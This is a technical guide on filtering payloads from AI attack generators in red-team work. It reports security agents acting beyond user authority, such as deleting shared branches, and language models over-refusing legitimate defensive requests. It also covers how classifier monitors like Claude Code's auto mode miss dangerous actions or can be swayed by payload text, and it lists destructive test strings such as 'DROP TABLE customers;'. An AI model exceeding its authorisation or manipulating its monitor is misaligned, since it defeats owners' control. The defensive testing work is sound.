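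Seven of the 12 agents had guardrails, such as rules against destructive commands or forbidden destinations, and all of the guardrails failed. These agents generally have an orchestrator, which runs the model and issues commands, and a worker, usually a container, which carries the commands out. The guardrails all checked the orchestrator's commands, but an attacker's code running in the worker could act without a command from the orchestrator, so the guardrails had nothing to check.

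RedAmon, one of the agents, has a list of about 150 sensitive domains that it must not contact. It uses regular expressions to check the target when the user sets up a test, and a language model to check each later action. But nothing monitors the worker's network traffic, so code running on the worker could contact any of those domains. In 10 of the 12 agents, the researchers also found a way to get from the worker to the operator's computer.

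A payload filter in the orchestrator would fail in the same way, however good its rules were. Pasquini and colleagues assume that attackers will sometimes succeed in manipulating the model, and recommend a design that limits the damage:

- Treat the worker as if an attacker already controls it, and keep passwords and keys out of it.
- Separate it from the orchestrator, with as few connections between them as possible.
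- Send all the worker's traffic through a proxy outside the worker, with rules that neither the worker nor the model can change.
- Enforce other limits in the operating system instead of checking the text of commands beforehand.
- Put tools that need special privileges in their own containers, and let the model use only a narrow set of their functions.

They see little value in detailed rules about which commands the worker may run, because the worker is disposable. This makes sense for protecting the operator's computer, but not for protecting a live shop. Their proxy checks where traffic is going, so it would let through a `DROP TABLE` statement sent to a shop the team has permission to test. A red team that adopts the design should therefore add its payload rules to the proxy.

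The attacker in the study controlled the whole target and had no reason to destroy it. On a live shop, the attacker might be a stranger who has planted a file there. That stranger could hijack the agent and use the red team's connection to damage the shop.

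## Comparing pattern rules with a classifier

A pattern rule for `DROP TABLE` treats the payload the same way whatever the shop's owner has allowed. A classifier can take the owner's permission into account, which helps with a payload such as "cancel order 1001", where the harm depends on whose order it is. The best-documented classifier of this kind is Claude Code's auto mode. It guards a coding agent, whose work is mostly harmless, whereas nearly everything an attack generator sends is an attack. Its error rates are therefore only a rough guide to how well a similar classifier would filter payloads.

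### How auto mode judges an action

In one of the incidents that Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work within a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching their names against a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode handles such a command in five steps:

1. Claude Code checks whether the action uses a tool on a fixed list of safe ones, such as file search, or matches a narrow rule that the user has set. If so, the action runs at once.
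2. If the action only edits files inside the project, it also runs at once, because the user can review the edits later. Deleting branches on a server doesn't qualify, so the command goes to the classifier.
3. Claude Code assembles the text that the classifier will read, which consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations and everything the tools returned.
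4. In the first stage, a language model (Sonnet 4.6 in the original version) answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs.
5. If it answers yes, the second stage gives the model the same text and asks it to reason before deciding. The model compares the action with the block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for.

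Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the deletion. The request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It withholds tool output because an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page or file. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When it tried showing the classifier only the tool calls, fewer dangerous actions got through, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

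Withholding tool output also keeps useful facts from the classifier. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. A red team that hides the shop's replies from its classifier has the same problem with order 1001. The team's own code should give the classifier a list of test orders, stored where neither the generator nor the target can change it.

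### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' coding agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent was overeager | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

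The second stage examines only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can confirm or lift a block but can't add one. Each block it lifts removes a false block if the action was harmless, or adds a miss if it was dangerous. The figures imply that the second stage lifted about 95% of the false blocks, but also about 4% of the correct blocks on data theft and 11% of those on overeager actions.

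In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), which doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. A payload filter could similarly let a generator try to refund a hundred real orders because the operator's objective was "test the refund process thoroughly". Under Anthropic's current configuration guide, a message counts as permission only if it directly describes the exact action, so "force-push this branch" qualifies and "clean up the repo" doesn't. A red team could require its operators' objectives to meet the same standard.

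The 17% is the most relevant figure for a red team because it concerns real agents going further than they should, but it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set is missing dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to spot.

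The 0.4% figure is the least likely to hold for an attack generator. Anthropic measured it on everyday programming, where harmless actions usually look harmless, whereas a proof payload for SQL injection is an attack and looks like one. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar check in the coding agent Codex, warns that mistakes are especially likely in "adversarial or unusual contexts". OpenAI reports that this check approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, also in ordinary software work.

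### A classifier against 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were joining a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, where they approved or refused the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about this prompt.

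The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that only one side blocked, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

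The study's testers reviewed a stream of mostly routine prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. A shop owner looking at three held payloads a day would probably do much better than 13.6%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made the classifier's task easier than it would be with borderline payloads. Anthropic was testing its own product and gives no false-block rate for the study.

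For a red team, the fall from 17% to 5% is the most useful result, because it is a reason to hold few payloads for approval. It may be better to ask people to approve plans, since the same post reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. Plans may contain more to object to, but a reviewer might also pay more attention to a plan for testing the refund process than to the 200th request made under it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

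### Telling the classifier what the owner has authorised

A classifier that judges harm in general may block proof payloads, as a content moderation filter may. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a related problem in language models, which sometimes refuse to help defenders. In 2,390 examples from a US college network defence competition, the models refused requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack. Telling the models that the user had authority to do the task made them refuse more often.

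The models in that research were deciding whether to help, which is a different task from judging a payload. Even so, a red team that builds its classifier from a general-purpose model should check whether adding "this test is authorised" to the prompt reduces or increases false blocks.

The topic of a request is a poor guide to harm in security work. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) give the example of a port scanner, which can find open ports on a network for a security team or a criminal. When they test models, they score a request the same way whether or not the user claims to be a penetration tester. This makes sense for a public chatbot, where anyone can make that claim.

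A real red team does have permission, and its classifier needs a description of what that permission covers. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) stresses that the boundary of a test belongs to the client, who may learn only from the final report that the agent crossed a limit set in its prompt. The classifier should therefore read the description from a file that the owner has approved and the generator can't edit. Anthropic's auto mode similarly ignores classifier settings stored in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could contain settings that grant it extra permissions.

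Once the classifier has that file, the team can ask it whether the payload would do more than the owner allowed, instead of whether the payload is harmful. For the web shop, the input might look like this:

| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Authorised systems | The shop and its chatbot, but not the card-payment company |
| Permitted logins | Two test customers and one test member of staff |
| Permitted impact | Read the database's version number; change test orders only |
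| Exceptions | One email to the red team's own mailbox |
| Facts the payload doesn't show | Orders 2001 to 2010 are test orders |
| The attack | The objective, the destination, the exact payload and its text before any transform |

*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the boundaries of a test, grades each task using a similar list of forbidden systems, identities and operations, with any exceptions. Each prohibition includes a reference to the clause it comes from in the agent's instructions. A payload filter could do the same for its rules, so that a reviewer can check each blocked payload against the owner's words.

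The contract for a test may not specify some of these inputs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) examines a short engagement letter that lets an agent test every subdomain of a shop's website using only GET and HEAD requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything. The letter doesn't specify whether the agent may follow a redirect to another domain. It would also permit a GET request to a web address that clears the shop's catalogue, because it restricts the type of request but not its effect.

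In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how auto mode handles unclear permission. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while trying to carry out these requests. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it examined, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

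Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made the requests ambiguous. For a red team, the results suggest that a vague scope can increase both misses and false blocks. An operator can fix that before the test by writing a clearer scope, without changing the classifier.

Some doubtful cases will remain, and a person should decide them. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of an owner who authorises every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com. The agent then discovers internal-staging.example.com. Read literally, the scope includes this site, though the owner may well have meant to exclude it. The paper suggests a model that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the probability were 0.55, the question would go to a person. Ordinary code would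 have included the site without human review. It is still the better choice for addresses the owner has listed exactly, because it can't misclassify them.

More context also seems to have helped auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

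When a generator delegates work to other agents, the owner's limits can get lost. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task. A red team can give the classifier the owner's file at every check, whichever agent wrote the payload.

### Rules and classifiers on the same commands

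Two research projects compared pattern rules with language models, giving both methods the same agent actions. Liu and colleagues compared their 22 patterns for shell commands with a language model that received a description of the main threats and judged each command in one word. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a list of 50 patterns, a larger set of 170 rules and a language model on 300 actions, including file operations and web requests.

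| Test | Check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 22 patterns | 83% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model | 33% | 11% | 46 ms |
| Yang | 50 patterns | 88% | 0% | 0.05 ms |
| Yang | 170 rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| Yang | Language model | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| Yang | 170 rules and language model | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

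(Yang's figures for harmless actions include those that drew only a warning.)

In both tests, the short pattern lists blocked nothing harmless but missed most of what was dangerous. The 22 patterns weren't written for every kind of harm in the test, so Liu and colleagues' separate results for 26 destructive commands are a fairer guide to how a payload filter would perform. The patterns caught 13 of the 26, and the language model caught 22.

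The language model had its clearest advantage on disguised commands, catching 98% of them where the patterns caught 39%. On the published exploit scripts, where the patterns did best, the model caught only 2 more of the 123 and blocked 27 harmless commands instead of 2. (The model's counts follow from the scores in the paper.)

Yang's 170 rules did far better than either short list, but Yang wrote both the rules and the test. Results were similar in a second test of 630 actions, where the rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones. By then, Yang had added rules for some of the actions that the earlier version got wrong. The rules would probably miss a larger share of dangerous actions that Yang had never seen.

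Classifier results depend heavily on the model and its setup. Liu and colleagues tried three ready-made safety classifiers, which caught between 30% and 82% of the dangerous commands. The one that caught 82% also blocked 46% of the harmless ones. Yang found that a single language model blocked 7.5% of harmless actions when given a short prompt asking for a safety verdict, but 96.2% when run inside NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling chatbots.

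Neither project used payloads from an attack generator or gave the checks an owner's written scope, and no published study appears to have compared rules with a classifier using both. The "harmless" examples were all ordinary work and included no proof payloads. A red team may therefore see higher false-block rates than these, because its acceptable payloads look much more like its unacceptable ones than ordinary work does.

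### Seven practical differences

| | Pattern rules | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Forms that somebody has listed | Many unlisted forms, including paraphrases, but with no guarantee |
| Context | The text of the payload and any lists the team supplies | The owner's permission, the objective and earlier payloads, if the team supplies them |
| Repeatability | The same text gets the same verdict until somebody changes the rules | The verdict may vary between runs or change when the provider updates the model |
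| Explanation | The rule and the place of the match | A written reason, which may sound right and be wrong |
| Delay | Usually a few milliseconds at most | From tens of milliseconds to more than a second |
| Cost | Staff time to write and maintain the rules | A charge or computing time for every payload, and staff time to maintain the instructions |
| Manipulation | A new wording may avoid every pattern | The payload itself may influence the model |

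Repeatability matters when a team investigates a miss. A pattern rule gives the same answer each time the team reruns the payload. Yang ran the language model at its least random setting, but its provider still doesn't guarantee identical answers. The team can save each verdict with the model's version and the full input, but it can't rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn.

At 1.345 seconds per payload, the time Yang's classifier took, checking the 7,727 trials in Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout one at a time would add 2.9 hours to a run of about three hours. At 46 milliseconds each, the checks would take about six minutes, but Liu and colleagues achieved that speed by running the model on their own server with four high-end graphics processors. A two-stage check like auto mode saves time and money because only flagged actions need the slower reasoning, but an attack generator's payloads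 would probably trigger the first stage far more often than ordinary programming does.

A classifier is especially vulnerable to manipulation when the target is an AI application. Auto mode withholds web pages and files from its classifier because they may contain hostile instructions, but a classifier used as a payload filter has to read the payload. If the generator has written a message to convince the shop's chatbot that cancelling every order is routine, the same message may lead the classifier to approve it. The team can label the payload as material under examination and tell the classifier to ignore any instructions in it, which helps but doesn't remove the risk. A pattern rule doesn't have this weakness because it only matches characters.

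Anthropic reports an independent test in which none of 720 attempts to plant hostile instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. The result is weak evidence about the classifier, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode. The instructions were also in material the agent read, not in text it was sending to somebody else.

### Using both

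Since rules and classifiers fail for different reasons, a red team can use both and send a payload only if both allow it. Take 100 destructive payloads, of which the rules alone would miss 20 and the classifier alone would miss 17. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the classifier lets through 17% of the 20 payloads that the rules missed:

100 × 0.20 × 0.17 = 3.4

On average, 3.4 of the 100 payloads would reach the shop, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 17. It is 0 if the classifier catches everything the rules miss, and 17 if all the payloads the classifier misses are among the 20 that the rules miss. You can't tell from the separate miss rates which of these is closer to the actual number.

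The rules and the classifier may miss the same payloads more or less often than they would if their errors were independent. Both read the same payload, so both will probably miss a call to a stored database routine with a harmless-sounding name. But a classifier might pass `DROP TABLE customers;` because it wrongly treats the deletion as approved by the owner, while a rule would block it.

The paper by Liu and colleagues contains enough figures to estimate how often two of its checks miss the same commands. One is their 139-pattern checker, in the version that uses no language model, and the other is the language model judging commands by itself. On the same 220 dangerous commands, the checker missed 53 and the model missed 72. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 17 of the same commands. The paper also reports how often only one of the two was right, which implies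 that both missed between 33 and 39, about twice as many. The same doubling would raise the 3.4 in the example to about 7.

Other evidence on whether misses overlap is weaker. In Yang's larger test, the rules missed 22 of 344 dangerous actions, the language model missed 6, and the combination missed 1. If the misses were independent, the combination would miss about 0.4 on average, which is too close to 1 to show whether they overlap more than chance predicts. In the study with 1,053 testers, 110 dangerous commands were allowed by both people and auto mode, compared with about 100 if their misses were independent. This suggests that the misses of a classifier and a human reviewer overlap only slightly more than chance predicts, at least for clearly dangerous commands.

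Adding a second check also adds false blocks. In Yang's first test, the rules blocked 2.3% of harmless actions, the language model blocked 7.5% and the combination blocked 9.0%. That rate may be acceptable on a live shop, where a missed harmful action can destroy customer data. On a staging copy that the team can restore in minutes, the rules alone may be enough.

The rules should run first, and the classifier shouldn't be able to reverse their blocks. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, applies the user's fixed deny rules before it runs the classifier, and no permission from the user or the classifier can override them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and leave the classifier to judge the rest.

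Letting the classifier release payloads that a rule has held for approval rather than blocked would save the reviewer time, but it may also let more harmful payloads through. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by letting a language model decide some of their checker's borderline cases. On ordinary commands, this reduced false blocks from 6 to 3 out of 329 without adding any misses. But on the 600 commands that a language model had written in response to harmful requests, the number that got past the checker and ran successfully rose from 224 to 315.

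The researchers suggest that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands, though they haven't tested other pairings. Until somebody does, a red team should have a person decide on held payloads and avoid building the classifier from the same model as the generator.

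## Testing the rules, the route and the failure behaviour

A red team can't safely test its filter on the live shop, because a test payload that gets through a gap in the filter would delete the customer table. The team can instead test against a *recorder*, a small program that stores whatever arrives and executes none of it. The recorder has no database or command line behind it, so it saves `DROP TABLE customers;` as text in a file.

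The tests then go in this order:

1. Test each rule on its own.
2. Send test payloads through every route that the generator can use.
3. Break the filter on purpose and check that nothing gets out.
4. Run the real generator against the recorder.

A broken rule also causes failures in the later steps, where it is harder to diagnose.

### Building the recorder

The test should use the same proxy, firewall, rules file and generator machine that the team will use on the live shop. Only the destination should change, and the simplest way to change it is to make the shop's hostname resolve to the recorder's address inside the test network.

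The team should also block the test network from reaching the real shop, in case the generator goes to the wrong site, as Buchanan's agent did.

The recorder should accept encrypted connections, as the shop does. If the team uses unencrypted traffic instead, the tests could pass even if the proxy is set to forward the shop's encrypted traffic without reading it.

The recorder should save each request's bytes before it tries to interpret them, because a generator that sends raw bytes can produce malformed requests. An ordinary web server may reject these without saving them, so it makes a poor recorder. The recorder also needs some prepared replies for macros to use.

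### What arrived decides the result

Each test payload travels with its own ID in a separate header. Afterwards the team compares the recorder's file with the filter's log:

| Recorder | Filter's log | Meaning for a harmful payload |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrived | Blocked by the expected rule | The test passes |
| Nothing arrived | No entry | Something other than the filter stopped it, so the test proves nothing |
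| Payload arrived | Blocked | The filter logged a block but didn't enforce it |
| Payload arrived | Passed, or no entry | The rules missed it, or it avoided the filter |

The third row is the reason to trust the recorder over the log. A filter can record a match and still send the payload if it runs in log-only mode or forwards the start of a request before reading the end. The proxy's own traffic history doesn't show whether the payload was sent either, because yorishiro-proxy saves each request before trying to send it.

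Antivirus testers also judge a scanner by whether a file gets through. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization's web page *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* tries to download a harmless file that scanners treat as a virus. If the file arrives, the scanner has failed the check, whatever its control panel shows.

The second row is easy to mistake for success. If the recorder has crashed, no harmful payload arrives and every test seems to pass. The team can rule this out by sending harmless payloads along the same route and checking that they arrive.

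### Three harmful examples and three near-matches

Take the eleven built-in rules of yorishiro-proxy. For each rule the team writes three payloads that the filter must stop and three near-matches, which look similar but must arrive. Three of the rules might have these tests:

| Rule | Must be stopped | Must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | `DROP TABLE customers;`<br>`drop` on one line and `table customers` on the next<br>`DROP VIEW monthly_sales;` | "Do you sell a drop-leaf table?"<br>"raindrop tablecloth"<br>"Is there a price drop on this table?" |
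| UPDATE with WHERE 1=1 | `UPDATE products SET price = 0 WHERE 1=1;`<br>The same in small letters<br>The same with extra spaces between the words | `SELECT name FROM products WHERE 1=1;`<br>An update to one test product<br>"Please update me on where my order is" |
| Windows `format` | `format D:`<br>`FORMAT d: /q`<br>`format E: /fs:ntfs` | "Which file format do you need?"<br>"Preferred format: PDF"<br>"Please reformat the invoice" |

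The filter applies every rule to every payload, so a near-match for one rule must also pass the other ten.

Each rule needs at least three harmful examples. The DROP rule covers five kinds of object and the shutdown rule covers four commands, so three examples leave some of them untested. Including one example for each kind of object and each command would raise the number of harmful texts from 33 to 36.

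The team may decide to accept some failures. A rule that matches "drop table" will block "Please drop table 4 from our booking", and the team may prefer that to a weaker rule. Such payloads belong on a separate list of known errors. If they stay in the main suite, it never passes completely, and people stop looking at which tests failed. The team should still run the listed payloads each time, because a rule change may fix one of the errors.

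A team that also uses a classifier can test it on the same payloads, but should run each one several times because the verdict may vary.

### Removing one rule at a time

A test suite can pass because the rules work or because the tests are too easy. To find out which, the team copies the rules file, removes one rule, restarts the filter and runs the tests again. The three harmful payloads for that rule should now get through. The team then restores the rule and removes the next. Testing 33 harmful payloads with each of the 11 rules removed in turn takes 363 checks, which run very quickly if the test program calls the filter directly instead of sending requests over a network.

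If you remove a rule and none of its tests fail, the block record usually shows why. Another rule may have stopped the payload. For example, `ALTER TABLE customers DROP INDEX email_index;` is a poor test of the rule for ALTER TABLE with DROP because it also contains `DROP INDEX`, which the DROP rule covers. The filter should still stop this payload without the ALTER rule. `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN email;` is a better test because the DROP rule doesn't cover columns.

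Overlapping rules do no harm, so the team can keep them. But every rule needs at least one test payload that no other rule catches, or the team could delete or break the rule without noticing.

If the block record still contains the ID of the removed rule, the filter is running on its old configuration, and the team's next correction to a rule might not take effect either.

The team can check the tests more finely by making small changes to a rule than by removing it. If they delete `(?i)` from the DROP rule, the lowercase payload should get through. If they delete the word boundaries, the filter should block "raindrop tablecloth". If a change like this doesn't affect the test results, the suite lacks a test for that part of the pattern.

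### Sending everything through five routes

Next, the team sends all the test payloads by each of the five routes that the *SafetyFilter* documentation lists:

11 rules × 3 examples × 5 routes = 165

The filter must stop 165 harmful payloads, and 165 near-matches must reach the recorder. The recorder should therefore finish with exactly 165 entries, not counting requests that only set up a test, such as the first request of each macro. The team has to compare the IDs as well as the total, because the total would still be 165 if one harmful payload arrived and one near-match went missing.

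The harmful text should appear as late as the route allows, or an early check will stop it and leave the later check untested:

- For resending, the tester adds the text as an edit to a harmless recorded request.
- For raw resending, the text is among the bytes that the tester supplies.
- For fuzzing, part of the statement is in the template and part is in the inserted value.
- For a macro, the recorder's first reply contains the text, and the second request inserts it.
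- For a modified intercept, the tester adds the text while the proxy is holding the request.

The pattern of failures usually points to the cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All 33 harmful payloads arrive by one route | That route skips the filter |
| One rule's 3 payloads arrive by all five routes, making 15 arrivals | The rule is missing or broken |
| One harmful payload arrives by one route only | The filter doesn't decode or inspect the part of the request that holds it |
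| No near-match arrives by one route | The route is broken, so its 33 stopped payloads prove nothing |

This is much more work than a quick check with one good and one bad payload. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), notes from a podcast on software testing, warns that a quick check doesn't show how a whole workflow behaves. For example, a background task may have permission to call the protected model directly, bypassing the guardrail.

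Each further route adds 33 payloads of each kind. yorishiro-proxy's raw replay isn't among the five routes, so it needs its own set. For commands over SSH, the recorder has to be a stand-in login server that saves each command without running it. If the generator translates its attacks, the tester should also send harmful English text through the translation step to test the check that comes before translation.

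### Causing faults on purpose

A filter for a live target should fail closed, and the team can confirm that it does only by making it fail. The team should use one of the near-matches as the payload in these tests, because a working filter would let it through. If they used a harmful payload and it didn't reach the recorder, they couldn't tell whether the fault or a working rule had stopped it.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
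|---|---|---|
| Missing configuration | Rename the rules file and start the proxy | The proxy refuses to start and reports the missing file |
| Invalid expression | Add a rule with an unclosed bracket | The proxy refuses to start and names the rule, instead of skipping it |
| Timeout | Add a delay to the check that is longer than its time limit | The filter blocks the payload and logs a timeout, not a rule match |
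| Oversized content | Pad the payload to one byte over the inspection limit | The filter blocks the whole request and logs it as too large |
| Crashed filter | Kill the filter while a request is passing through it | Nothing arrives, not even the start of the request, and later requests fail too |
| Direct connection | On the generator's machine, run a program that ignores the proxy setting | The firewall refuses the connection |

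In all six cases the recorder should receive nothing. The team then undoes the fault and resends the payload, without the padding if the fault was oversized content. If it still doesn't arrive, something other than the fault may have stopped it the first time.

Testers should write down the expected results before the test begins. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the US standards institute NIST, includes a control for checking that a system responds to invalid input in a predictable, documented way. Without written expectations, a tester who sees the proxy skip an invalid rule and carry on may assume this is normal.

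If the filter runs inside the proxy, killing the proxy in a crash test stops all traffic, which shows little about what happens when only the filter fails. Crashing only the filter's own code is more informative because it would expose a check that fails open after a crash, as yorishiro-proxy's plugins do by default.

Some systems automatically restart a crashed proxy, which may then run with its default settings, where *SafetyFilter* is off. After any restart, the team should therefore send a harmful payload to the recorder and check that it doesn't arrive.

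The direct connection has to start from the generator's own machine and account, because a tester's laptop may be under different firewall rules. The test can also mislead if the firewall treats the recorder and the shop differently: if it blocks only the shop's address, a direct connection will still reach the recorder, and if it blocks only the recorder's, the test will pass while the shop stays exposed. A firewall that refuses every destination except the proxy avoids both problems. NIST likewise tells organisations that link networks with different security policies to avoid creating any path around the enforcement mechanism.

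### A full run against the recorder

The tests so far use payloads and routes that somebody thought of. The real generator may write a script that opens its own connection or puts a payload in an unusual header, so the last step is to run the generator with its normal objectives and tools.

The team then compares three counts. Suppose the generator's log shows 2,000 attempts to send a payload, the filter's log shows 1,960 passes and 38 blocks, and the recorder has 1,962 entries. Two attempts are missing from the filter's log, and the recorder has two more payloads than the filter passed. Those two payloads reached the recorder without going through the filter, and their IDs or contents should show which script sent them.

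If the generator writes a script that sends payloads without logging them, the generator's own count will be too low. Comparing the filter's entries with the recorder's still works, because a payload that bypasses the filter appears only in the recorder.

In this run, the recorder can't return the shop's real search results or let the generator log in, so a generator that adapts to replies may never get past the first steps of an attack. Prepared replies from an earlier test on a staging copy will take it a little further. To test the later stages, the team can put a recorder in front of a disposable staging copy and have the recorder save each request before passing it on. Payloads are no longer harmless in this setup, so the team should use it only after the other runs have passed.

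### A harmless marker that the filter must stop

Between full tests, the team needs a quick way to check that the filter is working. Antivirus software has had one since the early 1990s in the EICAR test file, a string of 68 characters that antivirus vendors have agreed to treat as a virus. The file is a real program, but it only displays a message with its own name. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), its creators wanted a string that a helpdesk worker could read out over the telephone, so that a customer could type it in and see whether their antivirus reacted.

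EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Sending `DROP TABLE customers;` to a live shop to test the filter would carry a similar risk, because the command could delete the customer table if the filter failed.

A red team can invent a marker, such as `PAYLOAD-FILTER-TEST-STOP`, and add a rule that blocks it. The filter should always allow a second string, `PAYLOAD-FILTER-TEST-PASS`. Before each run, the launch script sends both strings by every route to the team's recorder at an in-scope address. If the recorder receives the marker or fails to receive the second string by any route, the script exits without starting the generator.

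The script should also send the marker to the shop. A proxy can have settings that apply only to one host, such as a rule to forward the shop's traffic without decrypting it, and a test with the recorder's address won't reveal them. If the marker reaches the shop's search page, the shop will only search for an odd phrase. The proxy's reply should show that the safety filter blocked the marker, and the owner can search the shop's logs to confirm that it never arrived.

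The marker's rule should be an ordinary rule in the same file as the others. AMTSO notes that scanners rarely respond to the EICAR file exactly as they do to real malware. Similarly, a payload filter that handled the marker in special code could stop it even when the rules file had failed to load. Putting the marker's rule last in the file also helps a little, because the test would then fail if the end of the file were missing.

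EICAR also offers its test file in a zip archive, and in a zip within a zip, to show how many layers a scanner opens. The equivalent here is to send the marker in Base64, or with added spaces that the URL has to encode. If the filter stops the plain marker but not the encoded one, its decoding isn't working.

The worm Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the EICAR test string, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened its definition so that only whitespace may follow the string and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. A red team might make a similar mistake by configuring its alert system to ignore any block record that contains the marker. If the generator then copied the marker into a destructive payload, nobody would be alerted when the filter blocked it. The alert system should ignore a record only if the payload is exactly the marker and the launch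 script sent it.

If the filter stops the marker on a route, payloads on that route go through a filter that is running, reading text and enforcing at least one rule. The test doesn't show that the DROP rule is present or that the filter would stop any other harmful payload. AMTSO says that the EICAR file, similarly, shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake". People have nevertheless used the file to compare how well scanners detect viruses, which it can't show.

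The launch script can check that the other rules are present by comparing a hash of the rules file with the hash of the version that passed the full suite. A match shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that the filter has loaded it, so the script should also query the proxy for its active rules.

The marker also shows only that the filter works at the moment of the check. At the speed of Dreadnode's run against Llama Scout, a filter that failed just after an hourly check could let about 2,600 payloads through before the next one. Checking every five minutes would reduce that to about 215.

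### When to repeat the tests

If the generator is sending only proof payloads, the log contains no blocks whether or not the filter works, so a broken filter may go unnoticed unless someone tests it. STIG Viewer's *The operating system must verify correct operation of all security functions* (2024), a copy of a US security requirement, gives the same reason for testing security functions.

Control SI-6 in NIST's catalogue is a useful template for deciding when to test. It requires an organisation to verify that its security functions work, alert named people if a test fails, and take a set action when it finds an anomaly. The organisation fills in the details. A red team could fill them in like this:

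| Blank in SI-6 | A red team's answer |
|---|---|
| Which functions to verify | The rules, every sending route and the response to faults |
| When to verify them | The marker at every start and restart; the full suite after every change and at least once a month |
| Whom to alert | The person running the test and the shop's contact |
| What to do about an anomaly | Stop the generator until a person has found the cause |

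SI-6 allows verification at events such as startup and restart, on command, at regular intervals, or in any combination of these. Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)* gives the version for FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, in which the events include startup or restart and the interval is at most a month. SI-6 also lets an organisation respond to an anomaly by restarting the system, but this is a bad choice for a payload filter because it may remove the evidence or bring the proxy back with the filter off.

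OWASP's requirement AR-017, "Safety Control Regression Testing After Platform Updates", calls for checking that safety controls still work after a platform is updated. It is a "must" only in the second tier of the standard. A platform that claims just the first tier hasn't committed to this testing, so a shop owner who hires one should ask whether anyone has tested the filter since the last update.

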